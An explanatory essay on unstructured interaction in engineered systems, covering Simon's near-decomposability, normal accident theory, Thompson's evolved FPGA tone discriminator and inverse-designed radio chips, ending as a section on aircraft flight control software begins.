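# Unstructured Interaction and Unpredictable Behaviour in Complex Engineered Systems

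## What it means for parts to interact without structure

Large engineered systems, such as aircraft, power grids and computer programs, contain thousands or millions of parts, far more than one person can keep in mind. Engineers cope by making these systems modular, which means dividing them into pieces that affect one another only through a few specified connections, called interfaces. An electrical socket is an interface. The designer of a kettle needs to know the voltage, the frequency, the shape of the plug and the largest current the circuit can carry, but nothing about the power station. The power station's operators can replace a turbine without telling kettle owners.

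In some systems the division between parts fails, and in others nobody made one. Each part's behaviour then depends on the detailed state of many others, and people cannot work out the behaviour of the whole from what they know of the parts. Engineers have met such unstructured interaction in nuclear plants, power grids and software. People disagree about whether artificial intelligence brings a new problem or more of the old one, and settling the dispute requires defining the problem carefully.

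### Why engineers divide systems

Definitions of modularity vary, but *Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2013), a study of software architecture, finds a common core. Design decisions inside a module depend on one another but not on decisions in other modules, and all the modules depend on shared standards, as the kettle and the power station both depend on the voltage.

Testing can be much faster when each part can be checked separately. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500, because the burglar can find the setting of each dial independently of the other nine.

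Counting the possible interactions shows the same thing for ordinary machines. Among 100 parts there are 4,950 pairs that might interact and 161,700 sets of three. At one test a minute, running continuously, the pairs take about three and a half days and the triples sixteen weeks, even with each part tested in only one state. If engineers instead sort the parts into ten groups of ten that affect one another only as wholes, there are 45 pairs inside each group and 45 pairs of groups, or 495 pairs to check. The triples fall to 1,320. These smaller numbers of tests are enough only if all influence between groups passes through their interfaces. A stray connection between parts in different groups would be among 4,500 pairs that nobody has tested.

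Modularity also has drawbacks. *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996), a set of notes for an MIT course on computer systems, lists several objections to building in nested groups: the design may need more components, it may rule out a function that somebody wants, and the right division can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) observes that simple, loosely connected designs often perform worse, which is why engineers do not use them for every system. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another saves fuel, but the connection also lets problems in one stage spread to the other.

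### Simon's near-decomposability

Few real systems divide cleanly. Simon's contribution was to describe the next best thing, and to argue that the world is full of it.

Herbert Simon began with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. Tempus builds each watch as one piece, which falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, for a total of 111 small assemblies. When interrupted, Hora loses about five steps of work. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred at each step, Tempus finishes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts, while Hora finishes a subassembly in nine of every ten.

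Simon put Hora's advantage at about 4,000 to one. His arithmetic is wrong, though his conclusion still holds. Saltzer credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with pointing out the error and gives a corrected calculation. If *p* is the chance of an interruption, adding any one part takes *T* = 1/(1 − *p*) tries on average, and each new try means assembling all the earlier parts again. Completing *k* parts therefore takes an expected *T* + *T*² + … + *T*ᵏ steps. With *p* = 0.01, Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps per watch and Hora needs 1,174, a ratio of 1,973. Simon had multiplied by the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per finished assembly.

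The parable concerns how complex things come to exist. Systems with stable intermediate stages get built, or evolve, much faster than systems without them, so they are the ones we should expect to find. Saltzer notes that this is different from advice to designers. A system that appears quickly may not have faced selection for stable intermediate stages yet, so the claim may not apply to it. Saltzer's examples include the early World Wide Web, which had no hierarchy until directories such as Yahoo began to impose some.

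Simon thought such systems share near-decomposability, meaning that interactions within each subsystem are strong, while those between subsystems are weak but not zero. He pictured a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperature within each room is nearly uniform after a few hours, though it still differs between rooms. After several days, it is almost uniform throughout the building.

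In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so once the rooms have settled, one thermometer per room is enough to measure everything of interest. The mathematical description is a table of the rates at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles. If the table lists each room's cubicles together, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some bound ε. The analyst decides how small ε must be, so near-decomposability is a matter of degree.

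Simon conceded that very few of all conceivable systems have this property. He nonetheless held that most things in nature connect only weakly with most other things, which he called the "empty world hypothesis". He acknowledged that his evidence might be skewed, because complex systems without such a hierarchy "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". He did not settle whether the world is nearly decomposable or people just notice the parts of it that are. He also noted exceptions. Consumer spending ties into most sectors of an economy at once, and nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions across great distances.

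Later writers have questioned whether weak interactions have weak effects. The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Simon on complexity*, calls the 1962 account a decidedly pre-chaos view, because in a non-linear system a small difference can have a large effect. Paul Cilliers of the University of Stellenbosch, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, made a similar objection. He argued that the connections that cut across the hierarchy are non-linear, so one cannot assume in general that their effects are minor. Weak links are guaranteed to have weak effects only if nothing downstream has a threshold. The building example doesn't show this problem, because a trickle of heat there causes only a trickle of warming. If one room had a sprinkler that opened at 68 degrees, the same trickle through the wall could flood the floor.

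### How far a change can travel

Simon's account concerns the strength of connections. Propagation cost is a cruder measure that ignores strength. It is the share of ordered pairs of parts, counting each part paired with itself, in which a change to one part can reach the other, directly or through intermediaries. Baldwin and colleagues describe it as the fraction of a system affected by a change to a randomly chosen component. Researchers have computed it for real programs with thousands of files.

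The procedure starts from a square table with a row and a column for each part and a 1 wherever one part depends directly on another. Multiplying the table by itself finds two-step paths, multiplying by the original table again finds three-step paths, and so on. The analyst then marks the cell for every pair connected by a path, including each part paired with itself, and divides the number of marked cells by the total number of cells.

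This example has six parts, A to F. An arrow means that a change to the part on its left can force a change in the part on its right. For each part, the table gives the number of parts that a change to it can reach, including itself.

| Links | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B→C and D→E→F | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| The same, plus C→D | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 21 of 36 | 58% |
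| The same, plus F→A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 of 36 | 100% |

Adding two links raises the figure from a third to the maximum, although no part is linked to more than two others. An engineer who inspected any single part would see almost nothing unusual.

Besides raising the number, the link from F to A closes the chain of six parts into a loop. Engineers can no longer settle A, then B, then C, confident that later work won't disturb what they have finished. Baldwin and colleagues call a set of parts that all depend on one another a cyclic group, and give the example of four components that must share a limited space. If one grows, the designers of the other three must revise their work, which may force the first designer to revise again.

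Propagation cost has two weaknesses. It gives Simon's building a score of 100 per cent, because heat from any cubicle eventually reaches every other, even though the building is his model of a manageable system. It also counts only the links that somebody knew to enter in the table, so a low score may mean that a program is well divided or that its engineers missed some links.

### Three sources of surprise

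People often call the behaviour of such systems emergent. In Simon's modest version of the idea, it is not trivial to infer the properties of the whole from the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. The parts cause all of the emergent behaviour, but people did not predict it, or could not practically have predicted it, from knowledge of the parts. Whether behaviour is emergent therefore depends partly on the observers, and it can stop being emergent once someone works out how it arises.

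Engineers sometimes define complexity differently. In *Engineering complex systems*, Ottino (2004) contrasts complex systems, which organise themselves without a central authority, with merely complicated ones, such as a mechanical watch. A watchmaker can understand each of the watch's roughly one thousand pieces in isolation and reassemble them. Ottino counts the United States power grid as complex because engineers developed its components but did not plan how they would all connect. This distinction identifies a real difference, but it groups together several ways a system can surprise its makers.

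One form of unstructured interaction is hidden coupling, in which one part influences another by a path that is not in the design. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant to the core, part of which melted. The zirconium was not part of the system for moving coolant, and it affected the flow only because it came loose. Studying the specified interfaces more carefully does not help with such a path, because the path is not among them.

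Other surprises come from combinations of events along paths that the designers did intend. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was largely of this type. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow traces it to four failures, three of which had happened before. The operators could have handled any one of these failures alone, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct and misleading. The operators made matters worse by following their training, and over half the core melted. The accident also involved a hidden path, because the designers had not conceived of a reaction between zirconium and water. Dulac and colleagues point out that parts can also interact in unsafe ways when they are all in perfect working order.

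Some systems can be built without anyone assigning jobs to their individual parts. For example, an evolutionary search program can arrange the cells of a chip into a working circuit, and training can set the connection strengths, or weights, of a neural network. Such a system has physical parts, but it need not have functional parts, meaning pieces with their own task that a person could state and check.

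These problems have different remedies. Shielding or separation can close a hidden path once someone finds it. Engineers can address unforeseen combinations by testing parts together, or by building in enough slack that people have time to respond. If a system never had functional parts, someone has to find a useful division after it is built, impose one during construction, or manage without one.

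A system can be large without its parts interacting in unstructured ways. A diamond contains an enormous number of atoms, but they repeat one simple arrangement, and Simon remarked that nobody would ordinarily think of a diamond as a hierarchic structure. A long polymer such as nylon is a chain of identical links. A larger system can have more interactions among its parts, but size alone doesn't determine whether it does.

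Randomness is also a separate matter, since the parts of a system can depend heavily on one another without any randomness. Engineers handle random events fairly well when the events are independent. If each of two seals has a one in a hundred chance of failing, and neither affects the other, the chance that both fail is one in ten thousand. On the space shuttle *Challenger*, as Leveson and colleagues recount, the failure of the primary O-ring, a rubber seal, led to the failure of its backup. The seals were therefore not independent, and multiplying their chances of failure was invalid. Confidence in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

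Chaos, in the mathematical sense, means that tiny differences in starting conditions grow until they make forecasts useless. It can arise with very few parts. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz produced it with three short equations that specify every interaction. Conversely, a tangled system of a thousand dependent parts may settle into the same state every time it is switched on, even if no one can explain why or safely change one part. Cilliers makes the related point that chaos alone does not produce complexity in natural and social systems.

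### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow used Three Mile Island to build a general theory based on two variables. Interactive complexity is the potential for unfamiliar or unexpected interactions that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is little time or slack to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can replace an absent lecturer or withdraw a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can understand its failure as it happens but cannot stop it. Perrow classes nuclear plants as both complex and tightly coupled.

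Perrow argued that systems with both tight coupling and unexpected interactions will sooner or later have accidents that no amount of diligence prevents. He called these accidents normal, though they may be rare, because they follow from the nature of the system. His argument depends partly on a conflict over who should be in charge. Tight coupling requires fast, centralised decisions, because only the top of the organisation sees the whole, but unexpected interactions require operators to use discretion on the spot, because only they can make sense of small failures as they unfold. An organisation can hardly do both at once. Adding safety devices does not solve the problem, since every device is another part that can interact with the rest, as the zirconium did at Fermi. Perrow concluded that society should abandon, scale back or radically redesign the systems with the greatest potential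 for catastrophe.

The best-known reply came from Berkeley. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recounts that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began to study high-reliability organisations there in the mid-1980s. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, where people seemed to do dangerous work with remarkably few disasters. They credited habits such as a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to simplify, and a willingness to defer to whoever knows the job best. If organisations like these can run complex, tightly coupled systems safely for decades, accidents are not inevitable.

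Leveson and colleagues think the examples do not support that conclusion. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers split the airspace into sectors and flight phases, limited what passes between them to controlled events such as the handover of an aircraft, and kept planes far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues add that the high-reliability researchers themselves described people who "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. The record of air traffic control therefore shows mainly that decoupling works, which Perrow would not have denied, and it offers little guidance for systems that nobody has managed to decouple.

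Perrow's ratings don't always match accident records either. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet Leveson and colleagues note that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and that airliners very seldom crash. Mining is low on his chart but has killed people throughout its history. Part of the mismatch comes from comparing unlike dangers, since a bakery can have an intricate process but contain nothing explosive. Part comes from rating whole industries, when engineers can design two plants of the same type with quite different amounts of coupling. Perrow also acknowledged in a footnote that he might have inferred some ratings from a rough idea of how often each system has accidents. That would be a more serious problem, because ratings made that way would fit the accident record without explaining it.

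Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory's concepts are too poorly defined to establish what it covers, and that it applies to very few accidents. Perrow's judgement supports the second objection, since he did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as true system accidents. The theory is also hard to refute. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* identifies two reasons: an accident-free record never rules out a future accident, and whether an event was a normal accident depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system.

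Few researchers have tried to quantify complexity and coupling. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, knew of only one earlier attempt, in which Frederick Wolf built an index of complexity for oil refineries from their process units, links and nodes. Refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more fires, explosions and accidental releases. This supports Perrow, but only within one industry and for one class of accident. Sammarco had 32 people operate a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting control system, then rate how predictable, observable and usable it was. The ratings fell as complexity rose, and five of fifteen measures of the system's dependency graph correlated with them. However, the study measured perceptions rather than accidents. Its measures were based on three attributes from Perrow's list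 for complexity, so they did not cover coupling.

Coupling may be the harder of Perrow's two variables to judge in advance. Before the year 2000, many people feared that date errors in computers would set off a worldwide chain of breakdowns. Failures occurred but stayed isolated. Perrow credited the repair work, and also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. The two variables have proved more useful for describing what went wrong in an accident than for forecasting where the next one will happen.

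### Three questions, and the difference between kind and degree

Since no accepted scale of complexity exists, it is safer to ask about particular abilities that modularity is supposed to give engineers. Three questions cover most of the ground:

1. Do the parts affect one another only through specified interfaces?
2. Can people test the parts separately, and rely on the results once the parts work together?
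3. Can people trace a fault to one place and repair it there without upsetting the rest?

The answers to the questions about testing, repair and interfaces often agree, but they can differ. Investigators traced the individual failures at Three Mile Island quite precisely, although testing each component alone would not have predicted the accident. Testing and repair may work well for years despite a hidden path, until some unusual condition activates it. In a closed loop of six parts, every connection may be documented and intended, but knowing this helps very little with repair.

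The answers also depend on the level of description. An airline treats a flight computer as one part that mechanics can unplug and replace, while the company that makes it has to deal with the thousands of parts and large amount of software inside. Simon remarked that scientists constantly treat very complex things as elementary, and that this usually works if they are careful. A system can therefore lack structure at one level and have it at another, so anyone who claims that a system lacks structure has to say which level they examined.

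This helps clarify what it would mean for AI systems to differ from other engineered systems in degree or in kind. A difference in degree would place AI systems further along the same scale. They might have more parts and more strong connections across whatever boundaries exist, and each useful test might take more resources. Existing methods would still apply, but they would require more effort and provide less assurance.

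AI systems would differ in kind from other engineered systems only if, for at least one of the three questions, the answer were "no" at every level of description for AI systems and "yes" at some level for every other engineered system. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who classes trained networks with complex adaptive systems such as ecosystems, argues in this direction. A single conventional machine that fails the same question at every level would refute the claim, as would the discovery of dependable functional parts inside a trained network. An unusual origin would not establish a difference in kind either, because an evolved circuit also lacks a designer's plan and involves no neural network.

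The example of the six parts shows that the two possibilities are not wholly separate. Each added link was a small change of degree, but the last one removed the only order in which engineers could have worked through the parts one at a time.

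## A circuit evolved on a chip without a design

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had a computer program search for an electronic circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. The program tried every candidate on a real chip and bred new candidates from the better ones. After about 5,000 rounds, it had produced a working circuit that nobody had designed. Nobody divided the circuit into pieces with separate jobs at any stage, so it is a clean example of a system built without functional parts. It is also small, because the search had only 100 of the chip's logic cells to work with.

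### How the search worked

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose cells a user can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. Thompson confined the search to a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell takes signals from its four neighbours and computes a simple logical function of them, such as AND. In each direction it sends out either the result or one of the incoming signals. Each cell is set by 18 bits, so the corner takes 1,800 bits and has about 10⁵⁴² possible settings. None of them can damage the chip, so the program could try any it generated.

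The circuit received square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz and had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock or a few external timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds in less than five nanoseconds, so even a chain of all 100 cells would delay a signal by less than half a microsecond. The faster tone, by comparison, stays high for 50 microseconds at a time, and the slower one for 500. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

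The program was a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. In each generation it loaded every string onto the chip, scored the resulting circuit and made 50 new strings. One was an exact copy of the previous best. The program chose parents for the other 49 by rank, so that the best circuit had about twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. It often spliced two parents together, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

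To score a circuit, the equipment played ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency, and added up the output voltage over the length of each tone. The fitness was

F = (1/10) × | *k*₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit scores well if its average output for one tone differs greatly from its average output for the other. Either tone may give the higher voltage, because the formula takes the absolute value. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ differ by less than 1 per cent. Thompson chose them so that a plain wire from input to output would score zero. Otherwise, a small measurement effect gave such useless circuits a score above zero, and the search got stuck on them. His earlier experiments had counted only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. They failed because the search needs a score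 that rises with very small improvements.

Each test took about five seconds and the whole run took two to three weeks. Thompson watched the best circuit's output on an oscilloscope as the generations passed.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz; still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
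| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz; high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct except for infrequent spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible fault |

Thompson wrote that the waveforms around generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly, so its output usually jumps to fully high or fully low. Digital designers follow rules that keep this two-valued description accurate. The most familiar rule is to let signals change only on the tick of a clock. The genetic algorithm had no such rules, so it could use any behaviour of the transistors.

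Nothing in the procedure favoured modularity. The score depended only on the output voltage, and the 1,800 bits described the cells one at a time, with no way to mark a group of cells as a unit. A mutation that connected two distant regions was likely to spread if it improved the output. The final circuit was full of feedback loops, and its wiring showed no division into modules.

### Cells that mattered without a connection

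Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit was using. He first traced every path in the wiring diagram that could reach the output, which ruled out about half of the cells and wires. Next he ran a program that picked a cell at random, held its output at a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If performance suffered, the program released the cell. Otherwise it kept the cell's output constant and moved on to another. Eventually 32 cells remained that the program could not hold constant without worsening the circuit's performance.

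Thompson had not found some of the 32 cells by tracing the wires, because they had no connected path to the output. Yet holding their outputs constant made the circuit perform worse, so they must have influenced their neighbours by some route other than the wires between cells. Thompson suggested the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Either would be hidden coupling, even though the chip's manufacturer had documented every connection.

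The program searched for unneeded cells by testing them one at a time, which missed small effects that added up. Fixing any one of certain cells in the top-left corner did too little harm for the tests to detect, but by the time the program had fixed all of them, the harm was obvious. Thompson had to finish the search by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch rare spikes.

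The circuit also depended on temperature. During the search the chip's case had stayed within about five degrees of 31.2 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped out for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the fault appeared in the output for the 1 kHz tone instead. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended entirely on the behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

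Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the search had restored perfect performance. It did this by keeping changes that raised the score, without anyone identifying and replacing a faulty cell. When Thompson moved the new population back to the original region, the circuit that had performed best in the new region did worse.

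### What a second analysis explained

Thompson later returned to the circuit with Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex. To measure its internal signals, they had to route them out to the chip's pins, which sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, complained that test equipment can reach only a small region of a commercial FPGA, and built a separate test platform for such experiments.

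They first treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate and drew the corresponding diagram. It showed three sections, which they labelled A, B and C. A high input breaks the feedback loops in A and B, and every gate in those two sections settles to a fixed value within about 20 nanoseconds. Section C is a loop that holds the output steady. When the input falls, A begins to oscillate, and its pattern over the first 100 nanoseconds depends on how long the input had been high. B and C convert that pattern into a steady high or low output within 200 nanoseconds of the fall.

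This explained the grey cells, which all lay on or beside the paths that carry signals from A to B and C, where the exact delay is crucial. When Thompson and Layzell varied those delays in a simulation, they got faults similar to those caused by interfering with the grey cells.

It did not explain how the circuit measured time. The circuit seemed inactive while the input was high, yet its behaviour afterwards depended on whether the input had been high for 50 microseconds or 500. The two researchers found this hard to believe, so they checked for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They monitored at least one signal in every feedback loop and saw no activity. They also built a detector for very brief pulses that might have been circulating unseen, and found none.

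The researchers never reproduced the circuit's behaviour, either in a simulation of the complete circuit or in a version built from separate chips that imitated the original gates and their relative delays. They ruled out self-heating and several electrical explanations. They guessed that some unknown stray capacitance was slowly charging or discharging during the pulse, but could not confirm this.

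Thompson and Layzell also compared the finished circuit's first ancestor that responded to frequency at all with its immediate predecessor, which did not. The two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell did not use. By the chip's specification these changes should have had no effect, but they started the line that led to the finished circuit.

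Thompson and Layzell concluded that the circuit was highly unlikely to misbehave in the long term, even though its central mechanism was unknown. The fitness test could not show this, because it lasted only five seconds and some circuits with feedback run normally for a long time before switching abruptly to another mode of behaviour. However, the input went high at least a thousand times a second, and each time it forced the whole circuit into the same fixed logic state, so an error in the logic could not build up from one cycle to the next.

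This argument is good and does not require a full explanation of the circuit, but it covers only the circuit's own dynamics. The unknown effect that records the length of a pulse survives the reset, since otherwise the circuit could not work. The argument cannot rule out that this effect drifts as the chip ages.

The analysis also qualifies the claim that the circuit has no parts. Its individual cells lack specified interfaces, but Thompson and Layzell found three larger sections whose roles they could state, and they successfully modelled two of them. These sections were not a goal of the search and were not fully isolated from one another, but identifying them was enough to support a conclusion about safety.

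### What popular accounts get wrong

The experiment has become a favourite story among engineers, and retellings have exaggerated it. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) describes the apparently unnecessary parts as essential to correct performance, which is too strong for most of them. Thompson found that fixing one of the grey cells in the top-left corner only introduced stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing the one at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely, but two working connections passed through that cell, even though its own function output was unused. In the later analysis, Thompson and Layzell described the effect of fixing the grey cells even more mildly, as occasional brief errors in the output.

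Thompson and Layzell tried the circuit on a different chip of the same model and reported that it performed worse, not that it failed, so their result doesn't support the story that it works on only one chip in the world. Thompson's original paper had raised that possibility but tested only a second region of the same chip. Only one step in the circuit's operation is unexplained, the one that turns the length of a pulse into a starting condition for section A, so it is also wrong to say that nobody knows how the circuit works.

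### Why designers restrict interactions and a search need not

Thompson concluded from the experiment that designers make circuits modular because they need to understand them, and that the electronics would work just as well, or better, without modularity. To design such a circuit on paper, a person would have to keep track of the equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon, all of which affect one another. Nobody can do this, so designers break a system into smaller parts, restrict how the parts interact until they can understand the interactions, and repeat the process at higher levels.

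A genetic algorithm does not need this concession because it never predicts what a circuit will do. It changes circuits, measures the results and keeps the better ones. The measurements include the effects of every interaction on the chip, known or unknown, without extra work. Neural network training has a similar freedom because it also adjusts settings according to their effect on a score. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he admitted that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

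Thompson seems right that a search can do without these restrictions. But restrictions also give engineers confidence about conditions they have not tested, which a score cannot provide. A conventional digital circuit usually behaves the same as it warms, until it nears its limit and fails. Its designer gets this tolerance by treating each signal as one of two values, without testing every temperature. Thompson's circuit was dependable across the ten-degree range it was exposed to during the search, and he thought it unreasonable to expect more.

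As a remedy, Thompson planned to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, hoping that the search would then find circuits that worked on any chip of that type. He later built such a controlled environment and named it the Evolvatron. This approach replaces a rule that covers all cases with a sample of cases, and Thompson acknowledged that success was uncertain because no one could test the circuits under every combination of conditions.

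The stable intermediate stages in Herbert Simon's parable of the watchmakers are subassemblies, whereas those in Thompson's search were complete circuits. The program always kept the best circuit so far, so an unsuccessful mutation never erased earlier progress. A system can thus develop gradually without having separable parts. The experiment did not show whether this still works for circuits much larger than 32 cells, and researchers who left the field often cited the difficulty of scaling up and the length of the tests.

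### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Another obstacle was that Xilinx stopped making the chip. Manufacturers later encrypted or withheld the format of their configuration files, so researchers could no longer set individual bits and know their effects. In 2015, hobbyists decoded the format for another company's inexpensive FPGA. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter used this chip to revive Thompson's method, with 96 cells and no clock, in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021).

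Researchers evolved an oscillator, one of Thompson's earlier and easier tasks, and then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, but the output recovered when the chip cooled.

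Whitley and colleagues had also laid out a simple oscillator by hand, and it ran on all four chips at frequencies between 9.4 and 9.9 MHz. The chips therefore differed in speed by about 6 per cent, which changed the hand-made circuit's frequency by the same proportion but made the evolved circuit fail completely. The comparison is rough because the two circuits had different tasks. In 2021 the team was still working on the tone discriminator itself, which takes far longer to evolve.

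Other researchers have run a similar search on a piece of physical material instead of a logic chip. In *Evolution in Materio*, at least one attempt configured the material to distinguish tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz, though others failed. This suggests that Thompson's result did not depend on a peculiarity of one chip.

### Radio chips that their designers cannot explain

The most practical use of unrestricted search is now in radio circuits. At very high frequencies, the shape of a piece of metal determines its electrical behaviour, and neighbouring pieces affect one another through their fields. Engineers usually manage this by combining a few familiar shapes, such as coils and straight lines. In inverse design, they instead specify the behaviour they want, divide the available area into small square tiles, and have a program choose which tiles to fill with metal, producing layouts that look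 like QR codes.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton helped pioneer the method. In *Deep-learning-based inverse-designed millimeter-wave passives and power amplifiers*, Karahan, Liu and Sengupta (2023) reported an amplifier that handles several gigabits per second. In 2024, Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues extended the method to structures with many ports. Sengupta said of the results in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

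Other groups have since measured strong performance. *Inverse Design of Broadband Optimal Power Amplifiers Enabled by Deep Learning* (2025) describes a chip that delivers roughly 2.8 to 4.2 watts from 6 to 18 GHz, with an efficiency of 20 to 31 per cent. In *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner*, Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026) built two larger amplifiers, with a tiled section 27 millimetres wide. These produced over 25 watts at 2.75 GHz and reached a peak efficiency above 74 per cent. Zhou, Chang and Widén trained a neural network on 77,000 simulated layouts to predict how a new layout would behave, and a genetic algorithm used these predictions to score candidate layouts.

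Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California design circuits without machine learning. They start from a recognisable shape such as a spiral, flip tiles at random on up to seven layers of metal, simulate the circuit after every change, and undo any change that does not help. A commercial foundry has made their chips. According to Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, their power amplifiers exceed 30 per cent efficiency on chips smaller than a grain of rice. Both researchers say they cannot yet explain why the layouts work.

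Thompson's program scored circuits on a physical chip, flaws included, while the radio programs score them using a simulation or a prediction trained on simulations. The radio programs can exploit any coupling that the simulator contains, but not the flaws of a particular chip, so a layout that works should work on every copy. The complicated interactions also stay inside a component with a few specified ports, which other engineers can measure and use without understanding the circuit between them.

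Designs found by search can be partly explained afterwards. Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements*, made a filter from a 13 by 13 grid, and its measured behaviour agreed closely with the simulation. They then mapped the electric field above it with an optical probe. At frequencies the filter lets through, they saw a continuous path from input to output, much like an ordinary transmission line. Near the cut-off, they saw standing waves similar to those in a conventional filter. The team claimed only that the patterns "somewhat correspond" to known designs.

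Repair is harder because a designer who doesn't know what each tile does can't tell which one to change. Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave the problem to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* The model received each layout as text and had no calculator or other tools. It correctly identified the main connections in all 22 layouts it read and described each layout as a circuit of standard components. Its predictions had roughly the right shape but placed features about 16 per cent too low in frequency.

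Zhou and Sengupta then gave the model seven designs that had missed their specifications. It could change at most twelve tiles in each and request five simulations. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. In one case it identified a metal plate connected only to ground, and changed two tiles to attach the plate to the signal path. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46. The model had diagnosed and repaired a local fault in a layout that no person had divided into parts. It is still unknown whether the model does better than simple trial and error, because the researchers did not compare it with random edits made under the same limits.

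## Aircraft flight control software

Aircraft makers limit how the parts of a flight control system can affect one another, whereas Thompson's search put no such limits on the cells of a chip. They divide an airliner's flight controls into sensor units and computers, specify what each may send to the others, and test every unit alone before testing it with the rest. Despite these precautions, unforeseen interactions have thrown passengers against the ceiling.

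In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The Airbus A320, introduced in 1988, was the first civil aircraft to give computers full authority over this process. The computers can limit the pilot's commands, and can move the surfaces without a command if they calculate that the aircraft is in danger. This section treats each sensor unit and each flight computer as a single part.

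### Qantas flight 72

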